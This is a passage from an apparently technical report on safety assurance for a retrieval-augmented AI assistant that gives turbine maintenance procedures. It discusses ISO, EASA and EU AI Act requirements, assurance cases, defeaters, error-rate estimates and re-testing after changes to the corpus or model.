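| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; ISO gave it the stage code for documents to be revised in February 2026 | Voluntary specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 and still current in August 2026 | Technical report, without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft; comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 | Voluntary specification once published |
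| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | EASA published it for comment in November 2025 | Proposal for detailed specifications |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August | Guidance in draft |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft; SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish in June 2026 | Voluntary standard once published |

EUROCAE's document list gave 31 December 2026 as the target date for ED-324, but the joint committee's August 2025 slides gave June 2026. That same August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. A developer who wants to cite the standard in a contract should first check that it is no longer a draft.

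None of these documents was written for systems like the turbine assistant. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning in general, and ISO says it does not detail any specific method, so it does not exclude generative models but does not address their peculiarities either. AI elements outside the vehicle, such as the turbine assistant, are beyond its scope, although ISO allows developers to use it as a reference where their own field has no guidance.

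TR 5469 is easier to apply because it distinguishes three uses of AI, and the assistant could involve all of them:

| Use of AI | In the turbine assistant |
|---|---|
| AI performs part of a safety function | The language model supplies the waiting time |
| A conventional safety function guards an AI system | Ordinary software compares the model's waiting time with a checked table and blocks a wrong one |
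| AI helps to develop a safety function | A language model extracts the figures for that table from the manuals |

The safety claim in the middle row is the easiest of the three to defend because it depends on software that engineers already know how to test. The risk in the last row is easy to miss. If the model copies 5 minutes into the table from revision 3 and nobody checks the entry, the guard will enforce the wrong figure.

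The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. No sufficient set of methods is known for Class III. A large language model that supplies safety figures by itself would be hard to place outside Class III today, while a small classifier that flags missing turbine types might qualify for Class II.

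The successor to TR 5469 keeps the same three uses. Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will contain the requirements, Part 2 the guidance, and Part 3 examples of application. According to a scope published during the project, the text applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, and gives specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC proposed no change of scope from TR 5469. Generative models therefore fall within the scope, but it doesn't specify which methods would be sufficient for them.

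### Generative models in the aviation proposals

Aviation is moving faster on generative models, though mostly in drafts. The SAE and EUROCAE committee seems to focus on models that learn a fixed task from labelled examples. Its taxonomy, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), describes itself as a scenario builder for AI technologies, "in particular supervised learning". *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility and flight path prediction as examples of desired uses of machine learning in aviation. Engineers can describe the inputs to both tasks, such as images from a known camera or positions and speeds, but a prompt full of text from manuals has no comparable description.

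EASA goes further in Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which give large language models as an example of "hybrid AI", a mix of machine learning and reasoning from stored knowledge. The slides also list troubleshooting support in aircraft maintenance as a use case, which is close to the turbine assistant's job. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA's formal proposal of that month sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to the rules for each area of aviation.

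EASA's draft concept paper of June 2026 may allow some uses of language models. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, but did not mention language models. A personal essay, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft explicitly includes them and would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on how critical their task may be. If the final text keeps these provisions, an assistant built on a commercial model could be acceptable for looking up paint codes but unacceptable as the only source of an isolation procedure.

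EASA assigns AI to levels according to the human's role. The turbine assistant would be at Level 1, the lowest level at which AI interacts directly with its user, because it helps a person gather information or make decisions. A low level of automation doesn't mean a low risk. The technician makes the final decision but can still be injured by acting on a wrong waiting time.

EASA's principle for tools fits the assistant better than the level does. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the developer should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. A technician can make this check by comparing the waiting time with a checked table, but not by reading only the cited page of revision 3.

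### Intended range, abnormal inputs, robustness and monitoring

EASA's paper suggests questions that regulators can put to applicants. Four of them concern the same problems as degraded context.

| Topic | What EASA suggests asking | A possible answer for the turbine assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended range | What are the limits of the operational domain, and what should nobody use the system for? | Trained technicians, K3 and K4 turbines, valid revisions only; no work on other types |
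| Abnormal inputs | Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? | Tests with the waiting time missing and with two revisions in conflict |
| Robustness | How did the developer verify performance, generalisation and robustness? | Wrong-answer rates measured as K3 procedures replace unrelated passages |
| Monitoring | How do people detect and manage degradation, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour? | A weekly check of logged passages against the register |

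The clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 cover similar topics. ISO's draft table of contents lists metrics and thresholds, the derivation of safety requirements, architectural measures, and data. For the assistant, a threshold might be the highest acceptable rate of wrong waiting times, and an architectural measure might be the comparison with the checked table.

Engineers can trace each behaviour of conventional software to a requirement, but they cannot do this for a trained model. According to mefby, EASA instead uses the "operational domain" in the first row as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers show that the model works well within stated limits, and the system must then recognise when it is outside them.

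For a camera, those limits might be a minimum level of light and a maximum speed, both of which the car can measure. The assistant can recognise a missing turbine type in the same way. It can't recognise an outdated revision from the prompt, so "valid revisions only" works as a limit only if the assistant has access to the register. A developer should therefore write each limit as something the software can check, and separately list the limits that depend on people.

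EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether people can realistically perform the role expected of them in abnormal operation. A developer who relies on technicians to notice an old waiting time would need to show that technicians do notice it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The documents discussed so far are voluntary or still proposals. The EU AI Act is law, and Article 15 sets its requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. This wording covers the corpus whether a lawyer regards it as part of the assistant or part of its surroundings. Revision 3 is an error, and revisions 3 and 4 together are an inconsistency.

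However, "as resilient as possible" sets no numerical limit. Providers have to choose their own accuracy measures and declare the levels in the instructions for use. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans may provide robustness, such as opening the controlled manual when the search fails. The article also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. A declared accuracy of 97% (illustrative) is hard to maintain if it was measured on last year's manuals.

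Other parts of the article apply less clearly to retrieval. It has a rule on feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Adding a document to the corpus doesn't change the model's weights, so it is doubtful whether a RAG system counts as continuing to learn. But the same loop can arise if technicians paste the assistant's answers into their job reports and the reports enter the corpus. The assistant may later retrieve its own 5-minute answer as evidence.

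The cybersecurity rule has a similar problem. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, so a planted manual doesn't qualify. The manual could count as an input designed to make the model err, which is another attack the rule lists. Even if it doesn't, the general duty to resist manipulation by outsiders covers it.

### When a retrieval system counts as high-risk

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and using retrieval doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. Under Article 6 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a system can qualify as high-risk in two main ways. One is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess. A RAG system that recommends treatment would qualify this way if it needed such an assessment as a medical device.

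A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law. A legal research tool like those Magesh and colleagues tested could therefore be high-risk when a court uses it but not when a law firm does, even though it may retrieve the same overruled case for both. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

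The turbine assistant is a borderline case. Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply, and the Act's definition of safety components includes those whose failure endangers people's health. But the recitals describe components that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An assistant that only answers questions probably falls outside this description, while one that unlocks the cabinet door when it determines that the wait is over is much more likely to qualify.

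An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). No provider has yet had to show compliance with Article 15, and no enforcement decision shows how strictly regulators will interpret "as resilient as possible".

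Article 15 itself only directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Conforming to ISO/PAS 8800 or TS 22440 doesn't by itself create this presumption, however good the evidence of conformity.

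EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15, so an aircraft maker would meet these requirements through aviation rules.

### A fixed model and a changing corpus

Most of these documents have in mind a component that developers train, test and release. In a RAG system, that component is only part of what determines the answer. If *D* is the corpus, *R* the retriever and *M* the language model, the answer to a question *q* is

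$$F_D(q)=M\big(q,\,R(q,D)\big)$$

Standards for machine learning mainly provide evidence about *M*, which stays the same until somebody replaces it. The technician relies on *F*, which can change with every upload. An upload can also affect answers about subjects the new document doesn't cover. If revision 4 ranks fifth of five and someone adds a K3 bulletin that ranks above it, the answer about the K4 can change although nobody has touched the K4 manual. A procedure that requires new tests whenever someone retrains the model would not require them here.

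Airlines regularly load new navigation data without asking a regulator to approve the flight computer again. This works because engineers specified how the computer uses each field, and suppliers control what goes into the fields. The assistant's developer can control the manuals in the same way, but has no specification of how the model will use a paragraph. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes both DO-178 and DO-200B as insufficient for AI-based systems. DO-200B's controls on data are still necessary for the assistant, but they don't provide evidence of how the model behaves with documents that have passed them.

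The developer can narrow this gap by defining the operational domain in terms of the context. For isolation questions, the rule might be that every prompt contains one valid passage with one waiting time, and no passage about another turbine type. Ordinary software can check most of this from labels and the register. Tests run under the same conditions then remain relevant for a new manual, at least if it resembles the old ones. They are weaker evidence for a manual that gives its waiting time in a footnote or in a bad translation, so the developer still has to test new kinds of documents.

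There is little official guidance on this point. Neither Article 15 nor the published scopes of the ISO and ISO/IEC documents name retrieval-augmented generation. EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific regulators mentions large language models only as an emerging technology for discussion at a conference. The clearest official reference to retrieval is in the *Generative AI Profile* (2024) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends reassessing a model's risks after adding retrieval-augmented generation. That advice is voluntary, and it applies when a developer adds retrieval, but the documents keep changing while the system is in use.

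## Building the assurance case and keeping it valid

The developer of the turbine assistant now has test results, filters, a citation check and a register of valid revisions, but still needs an argument that they are enough. That argument also has to stay true after the next manual arrives. (All turbine figures in this section are illustrative.)

### The top claim and its limits

The top claim might read: "The assistant is acceptably safe for trained technicians who look up procedures for K3 and K4 turbines while the register of valid revisions is connected." Each limit reduces the evidence the developer needs. For example, if the claim also covered offline tablets, the case would need evidence about old copies of the index.

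Two claims support the top-level claim. The first is that fewer than 1% of questions get a wrong answer. The second is that when a wrong isolation answer gets through, the technicians' voltage test protects them.

The 1% limit needs a justification too. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests deriving such limits from an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. Here the existing system is a paper binder, so the developer could measure how often technicians take a wrong figure from it.

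The assurance case should make a stricter claim for isolation questions than for other questions, for example that every waiting time on the screen matches the table of checked figures. On the earlier assumptions about isolation questions and skipped voltage tests, if 1% of answers gave too short a wait, someone would reach into the cabinet too early and without a test about once in seven years.

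The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") provides a structure for the whole case. Habli and colleagues divide it into four parts, which would cover these matters for the assistant:

| Part of the BIG argument | For the turbine assistant |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The company saves downtime, while the technician bears the risk of injury |
| System safety | The register, the fallback and the voltage test keep people safe inside and outside the stated use |
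| Purpose-specific model | The manuals, the retriever and the prompt make a general model fit for this job |
| General-purpose model | The supplier's tests and outside audits cover the language model itself |

Habli and colleagues want the ethics part of the case to rule out arrangements in which one group bears risk but gets no benefit. If the company used the assistant to shorten jobs and gave crews less time for the voltage test, this part would fail, even if the error rate stayed the same.

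The system part has to cover use outside the stated limits as well as inside them. For example, the assistant should decline when a contractor asks about a turbine of another make. Habli and colleagues suggest justifying the use of RAG in the purpose-specific part, but they mention it only briefly, so the developer has to work out the argument.

### Evidence and defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) phrases defeaters as exceptions that begin with "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.

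The same form works for the assistant. The percentages come from the earlier calculations, except that the corpus claim now assumes tighter control of the manuals.

| Subject | Claim | Main evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | At most 0.5% of questions get false or conflicting context | Comparison of the index with the register, and an audit of logged questions | Unless the manufacturer has withdrawn a manual and nobody has updated the register |
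| Retrieval | At most 8% get insufficient or distracting context | Recall measured on finished prompts | Unless technicians word their questions differently from the testers |
| Answers from sound context | At most 0.5% are wrong | Tests on questions the developers haven't seen | Unless the reference answers come from an outdated manual |
| Answers from insufficient or distracting context | At most 20% are wrong | Tests with cut-off procedures and K3 passages | Unless real faults are harder than artificial ones |
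| Answers from false or conflicting context | At most 50% are wrong | Tests with revision 3 alone, and with revisions 3 and 4 | Unless the remaining false passages are more convincing than the planted ones |
| Detection and fallback | The check stops 80% of wrong answers from insufficient or distracting context and 30% from false or conflicting context; the assistant declines if the register fails | Tests on known wrong answers, and deliberate disconnection of the register | Unless the same passages mislead both the model and the checker |
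| Technician | Crews test for voltage before touching a conductor | Observation on site, near-miss reports and trials on a training rig | Unless trust in the assistant leads crews to skip the test |

One mistake can defeat several of these claims at once. If nobody enters revision 4 in the register, the filter lets revision 3 through, the index agrees with the register, and a tester who looks up the "current" manual writes 5 minutes into the reference answer. The same missing entry would then undermine three pieces of the developer's evidence. The voltage test is the only safeguard in the table that would still work. Comparing the register with the manufacturer's own list each month would reveal the missing entry, provided that someone gets the list from the manufacturer rather than copying it from the register.

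People who build a case tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a newer approach to assurance cases, recommends searching systematically for defeaters to counteract this bias, and recording the results. Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy can serve as a checklist for the search. It has seven categories, including flawed logic, changes in the operating environment and weak evidence. They derived it from only six safety arguments in ten papers, so a reviewer who works through the whole list may still miss defeaters specific to retrieval.

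Reviewers also forget why they accepted a defeater. In *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the proposed remedy is a short record for each one. For the missing register entry, a card might contain:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The register can list revision 3 as valid after the manufacturer has withdrawn it |
| Who | A service engineer, during a review of the case |
| When | Found before release, with index version 41 |
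| Where | All isolation answers for K4 turbines |
| Why it matters | The filter, the citation check and the test answers all rely on the register |
| How people deal with it | A monthly comparison with the manufacturer's list; up to a month's delay remains; review after any mismatch |

The second half of the last row is the most useful part of the card because it lists the remaining risk and what should prompt someone to reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues drew their criteria from 46 papers and tried the cards on two case studies. They leave user studies to future work, so it isn't yet known whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

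### AMLAS when someone else trained the model

AMLAS covers the machine-learning component within the larger system. It has six stages, each with a pattern for the argument and a list of the evidence that goes into it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full AMLAS process.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote the guidance mainly for supervised learning, in which a developer trains a model on labelled examples. The turbine company would probably rent a language model from a supplier and never see its training data, so two of the six stages would need substantial changes.

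| AMLAS stage | What it asks for | For an assistant built on a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | Usable as written |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness | Usable, with a limit for each state of the context |
| 3. Data management | Suitable data for training and testing | The developer applies it to the manuals and test questions, and lists the training data as unknown |
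| 4. Model learning | A log that justifies how the developer built the model | The log covers the choice of model, the prompt, the retriever and the number of passages |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests on data hidden from the developers | Usable, and more important than before |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and monitoring in use | Usable, with every change to the index counted as a deployment |

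For stage 3, Hawkins and colleagues require data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A set of manuals is complete if it covers every turbine type in service, but it needn't contain equal amounts of text on each. Balance matters more for the test questions. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure whose data came from patients who were 93.6% male. A test set in which nearly every question concerns the K4 would be similarly weak evidence of how well the system answers questions about the K3.

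In AMLAS, test results support the claim that the model meets its requirements, and evidence about the training data and process gives extra confidence in that claim. The turbine company has only the test results, which leaves a gap in its argument. A supplier's statement that it trained the model carefully doesn't fill the gap, because nobody at the company can check whether the training was suitable for this use.

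More testing can compensate for part of this, and the company can also give the model less to do. Hawkins and colleagues note that backup from components that don't use machine learning may reduce the burden of proof on the model. If ordinary software takes every waiting time from a checked table, the company no longer has to show that the model copies waiting times correctly.

Stage 6 includes a log of erroneous behaviour, in which developers predict wrong inputs and outputs and decide how the system should respond. Hawkins and colleagues also require monitoring of the assumptions behind the case. The assistant can check its connection to the register, but no sensor can detect whether crews still test for voltage, so someone has to observe them in person.

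Hawkins and colleagues suggest monitoring whether inputs stay close to the training data. The turbine company doesn't have that data, but it can compare new questions with its test questions and flag subjects the tests didn't cover.

### The 0.95% estimate and the 1% claim

With the citation check, the assistant still answers 1.47% of questions wrongly, almost half of them because of false or conflicting context, so the company tightens its control of the manuals. It removes withdrawn revisions from the technicians' index, deletes duplicate copies and compares the register with the manufacturer's list. Suppose this cuts the share of questions with false or conflicting context from 2% to 0.5%, and the other 1.5% now get sound context:

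| State of the context | Share of questions | Wrong before the check | Share stopped | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 91.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.458% |
| Insufficient or distracting | 8% | 20% | 80% | 0.320% |
| False or conflicting | 0.5% | 50% | 30% | 0.175% |
| All questions | 100% | | | 0.953% |

The estimate is now about 0.95%, just below the target, but it doesn't yet prove the claim. Gohar and colleagues include "pseudo-precision" in their taxonomy and give a very similar example, in which someone declares a drone safe to fly because the forecast gusts of 17.9 metres per second are below its limit of 18.

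Every figure in the table comes from a sample. If the 0.5% share for the last context state comes from an audit that found five cases among 1,000 questions, the true share could be between about 0.2% and 1.2%. That uncertainty alone puts the total between 0.85% and 1.18%. The error rate with sound context matters even more, because it applies to nine questions in ten. If it also comes from five errors in 1,000 tests, it could be as high as 1.2%, and the first row alone would then exceed the target.

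The calculation also assumes that the check still stops 30% of the wrong answers from false or conflicting context, but that rate will probably fall. The check can detect a conflict when revisions 3 and 4 are both in the prompt, and better revision control removes those cases. Many of the remaining cases will involve a single false passage with nothing to contradict it. If the check stops none of those, the total rises to 1.03%.

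The wording of the claim also matters. If the assistant declines a tenth of all questions, about 1.06% of the answers it gives are wrong, even though fewer than 1% of all questions get a wrong answer. A developer who wrote "fewer than 1% of answers" into the case would therefore miss the target.

Direct tests can't practically confirm that the rate is below the limit when the estimate is so close to it. If the true rate were 0.95%, the developer would need more than 100,000 independent tests to have a 50% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1%. If the true rate were 0.5%, about 2,000 tests would give an 80% chance. Improving the assistant takes far less effort than measuring such a small margin.

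Controlling the manuals more tightly would not provide that margin, because the error rate would still be 0.78% even if the corpus never produced false or conflicting context. Nearly half of the remaining errors occur when the context is sound, so the next improvement has to come from the model, the prompt or the table of checked figures.

### Claims that software can check

An assurance case kept as a document can become outdated as soon as someone uploads a manual. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a Composable Assurance Framework that stores each claim in machine-readable form. Each claim has six fields: the property, a description, the measurement method, the value, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds.

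The evidence field contains a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which ties the claim to one exact version. For example, if a recall of 0.92 was measured on version 41 of the turbine index, software could use the hash to block the release of version 42 until somebody measures recall again.

Three kinds of rule connect the claims. Propagation rules calculate how an update or processing step changes a value. Aggregation rules combine values from parallel components, and dependency rules make one claim valid only if others are. Software can check the resulting network of claims before each release.

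Zhao works through a RAG chatbot as an example. Its knowledge base starts with 8,000 documents at an accuracy of 0.95. The team then adds 2,000 from a less reliable source, at 0.80, and a propagation rule averages the two:

$$\frac{8000\times 0.95+2000\times 0.80}{10000}=0.92$$

In Zhao's proof of concept, which uses illustrative values, a monitor samples 1,000 answers after release and finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the on-call engineers get an alert. Because the rate is also above 4%, the software automatically restores the previous version.

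The average of 0.92 describes the answers only if the system uses all documents equally. If the new documents supply half of the retrieved passages, as they might in the weeks after people add them, the average accuracy of what the model reads falls to 0.875. If they supply 80%, it falls to 0.83. A developer could use the logs to weight each document by how often the retriever returns it.

The rule also keeps the accuracy of the old documents at 0.95 whatever the new ones contain. This is wrong for maintenance manuals, because revision 3 is out of date once revision 4 arrives. Adding one correct document therefore lowers the accuracy of the existing ones.

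Another weakness is Zhao's dependency rule for "truthful", which requires accurate data and a recall at 5 above 0.90. A truthful system that answers from its documents needs both, but they aren't sufficient, because the model can still misread or ignore a passage. The only separate test of the model in the sample release policy is for resistance to attempts to get around its safeguards, so a model that invented every answer could pass as truthful. Putting the claims into a machine-readable form makes such a gap easier to repair, but the software will enforce the rule even if it is wrong.

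The monitoring figures need a confidence interval too. With 50 errors in 1,000 samples, the 95% interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. The whole interval is above the 3% alert limit, so the alert is justified. But it includes the 4% rollback limit, so these results don't establish that the true rate is above 4%. A system with a true rate of exactly 4% would produce 50 or more errors in about one of every 15 sets of 1,000 samples.

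The developer should still act without waiting for more data, because an unnecessary rollback may do less harm than a late one. Missing a real breach is more worrying, and a system with a true rate of 4.5% would stay at or below the 4% limit in about a quarter of samples. For a safety function, the developer might roll back whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds the limit and accept more false alarms. The interval is also valid only if the automatic fact-checker makes no mistakes.

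Rollback may also fail to help. Zhao suggests that the error rate rose because users had started asking about subjects the knowledge base covered poorly. An older version would probably cover them no better. For the turbine assistant, restoring an old index could bring back revision 3. The developer should be able to restore the model and the index separately, and to filter any restored index against the current register.

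Neither Zhao's case study nor *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which concerns a different kind of machine learning, is an assurance case for a RAG system in service. Habli and colleagues say case studies on actual AI systems are urgently needed. Until operators publish such cases, developers can't learn from them which arguments reviewers accepted or which defeaters appeared after release.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

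The 0.95% estimates how often the assistant is wrong, not how sure anyone should be that the argument is right. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes between a probability that is part of a claim and an assessor's degree of belief in the claim. For instance, an engineer might be 80% sure of the claim that the wrong-answer rate is below 1%.

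Several methods calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the evidence. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which treat lack of knowledge separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

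Proponents usually showed that their method gave a plausible result on one example. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs and looked for implausible results. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Only two of the twelve had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

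The turbine assistant shows how such a calculation can go wrong. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the retriever finds the needed passage, 99% sure that the model copies it faithfully, and only 10% sure that the manual is current. An equally weighted average gives 69%, but the answer can hardly be trusted if the manual is probably out of date.

Multiplying the three figures avoids that error and gives about 10%, but it creates another problem in large cases. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier recommended the product for independent claims, and a more cautious rule that adds up the doubts for claims that may be related:

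$$\text{confidence}\ge\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-c_i)\Big)$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence in each supporting claim. With 34 claims at 99% each, the product is 71% and the second rule gives 66%. Adding another good piece of evidence lowers both figures, so a thorough case can score worse than a thin one. Bloomfield and Rushby now accept that these results are too conservative and reflect little of the argument's structure. They no longer recommend either rule for general use.

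Their new method takes into account why a claim has several supports. For example, if testing and code analysis address the same doubt in different ways, the second can raise confidence instead of lowering it. They say the method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but recommend it only as an additional tool. In Assurance 2.0, assessors check the logic and the evidence, then search for defeaters, before they assign any numbers.

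This answers part of the criticism. A method that survives the known counterexamples is better than one that doesn't. But Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies to show that such numbers are trustworthy, and surviving counterexamples doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby give good examples of the problems with expressing likelihood only in words and with using numbers carelessly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

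*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. It argues that numerical confidence estimates are useful for comparing options even if they can't give an absolute level of confidence. It also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory as a way of gaining confidence.

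Effort is one barrier to wider use. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors express confidence in vague but familiar words, which software handles as fuzzy sets (sets with gradual boundaries). In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated that Certus takes less effort on average than the two older approaches, although its worst case is more complex. Diemert and Weber invented Certus, and their comparison does not address whether the results are right.

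For the turbine assistant, rough confidence estimates help the developer decide what to investigate next. If the assessors are 95% sure of the recall figures but only 60% sure that crews always test for voltage, the developer should spend the next month observing crews. The decision to put the assistant into service should depend on whether any serious defeater remains unresolved, not on these estimates.

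### Re-testing after a change

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every later update of the component. Repeating every test after every upload would be so slow that the company might delay adding important manuals. Zhao's framework requires re-checking only the claims that depend on what has changed. That saves work if the list of dependencies is complete, but this is hard to ensure for retrieval because a new document can displace passages on other subjects from the search results.

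After each upload, software can find the affected test questions by retrieving passages for every question again and comparing the finished prompts with the previous ones. If 150 of 3,000 prompts have changed, the developer repeats the answer tests for those 150 and adds questions about the new document. The other 2,850 results remain usable as long as the correct answers haven't changed. Comparing prompts won't always reveal such a change. For example, if revision 4 of a document makes the answer "5 minutes" wrong but fails to reach the index, the prompts stay the same.

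| What changes | What it can affect | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A document | The prompt for any question, and the correct answers | Safety figures and exceptions in the index; reference answers; every question whose prompt changed |
| The retriever, the passage length or the number of passages | Most prompts, and the cut-offs of the filters | Recall on finished prompts; the share of questions in each state of the context; filter cut-offs; answers |
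| The supplier's model or the prompt instructions | The answer to any question | Answers in every state of the context; refusals; the share of wrong answers that the check stops |
| The model that checks or grades answers | The measured error rates | Its agreement with people, for each state of the context |
| The users or their devices | The wording and mix of questions | A new sample of logged questions, and how crews use the answers |

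Changing the model requires the most work. The new model may be better on average but accept outdated passages more readily, so a higher score with sound context isn't enough. The check and its cut-offs need recalibrating because they may have relied on the old model's confidence scores. Recall measurements remain valid only if the new model doesn't also reword the questions before the search.

A supplier that hosts the model may change it even when the turbine company changes nothing. The contract should therefore name a fixed version and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. The company can also run a small set of test questions every day. If a change makes the model answer 3% of questions wrongly, a random set of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the same 100 every day adds little, so the developer should rotate the questions.

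Before switching models, the developer can run what Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. The new model answers real questions for reviewers to check, while technicians still see the old model's answers. This tests the new model on the current mix of questions without exposing technicians to its mistakes.

After release, counting wrong answers reveals problems slowly. Suppose reviewers grade 200 answers a week. At an error rate of 0.95%, they would expect about two wrong answers, but they would find four or more about one week in eight even if nothing had changed. Checking the assumptions can give an earlier warning. For example, software can compare every retrieved passage with the register and count those without a valid revision, which requires no grading.

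Urgent corrections need a separate rule. Suppose the manufacturer announces that the K4's capacitors need 30 minutes to discharge, and the full set of tests takes a week. Leaving revision 4 in use is dangerous, but adding revision 5 untested could also cause errors. The company can immediately block revision 4 and have the assistant decline all isolation questions about the K4. Deleting the old manual without blocking the questions would be unsafe, because the system would retrieve the K3 procedures instead.
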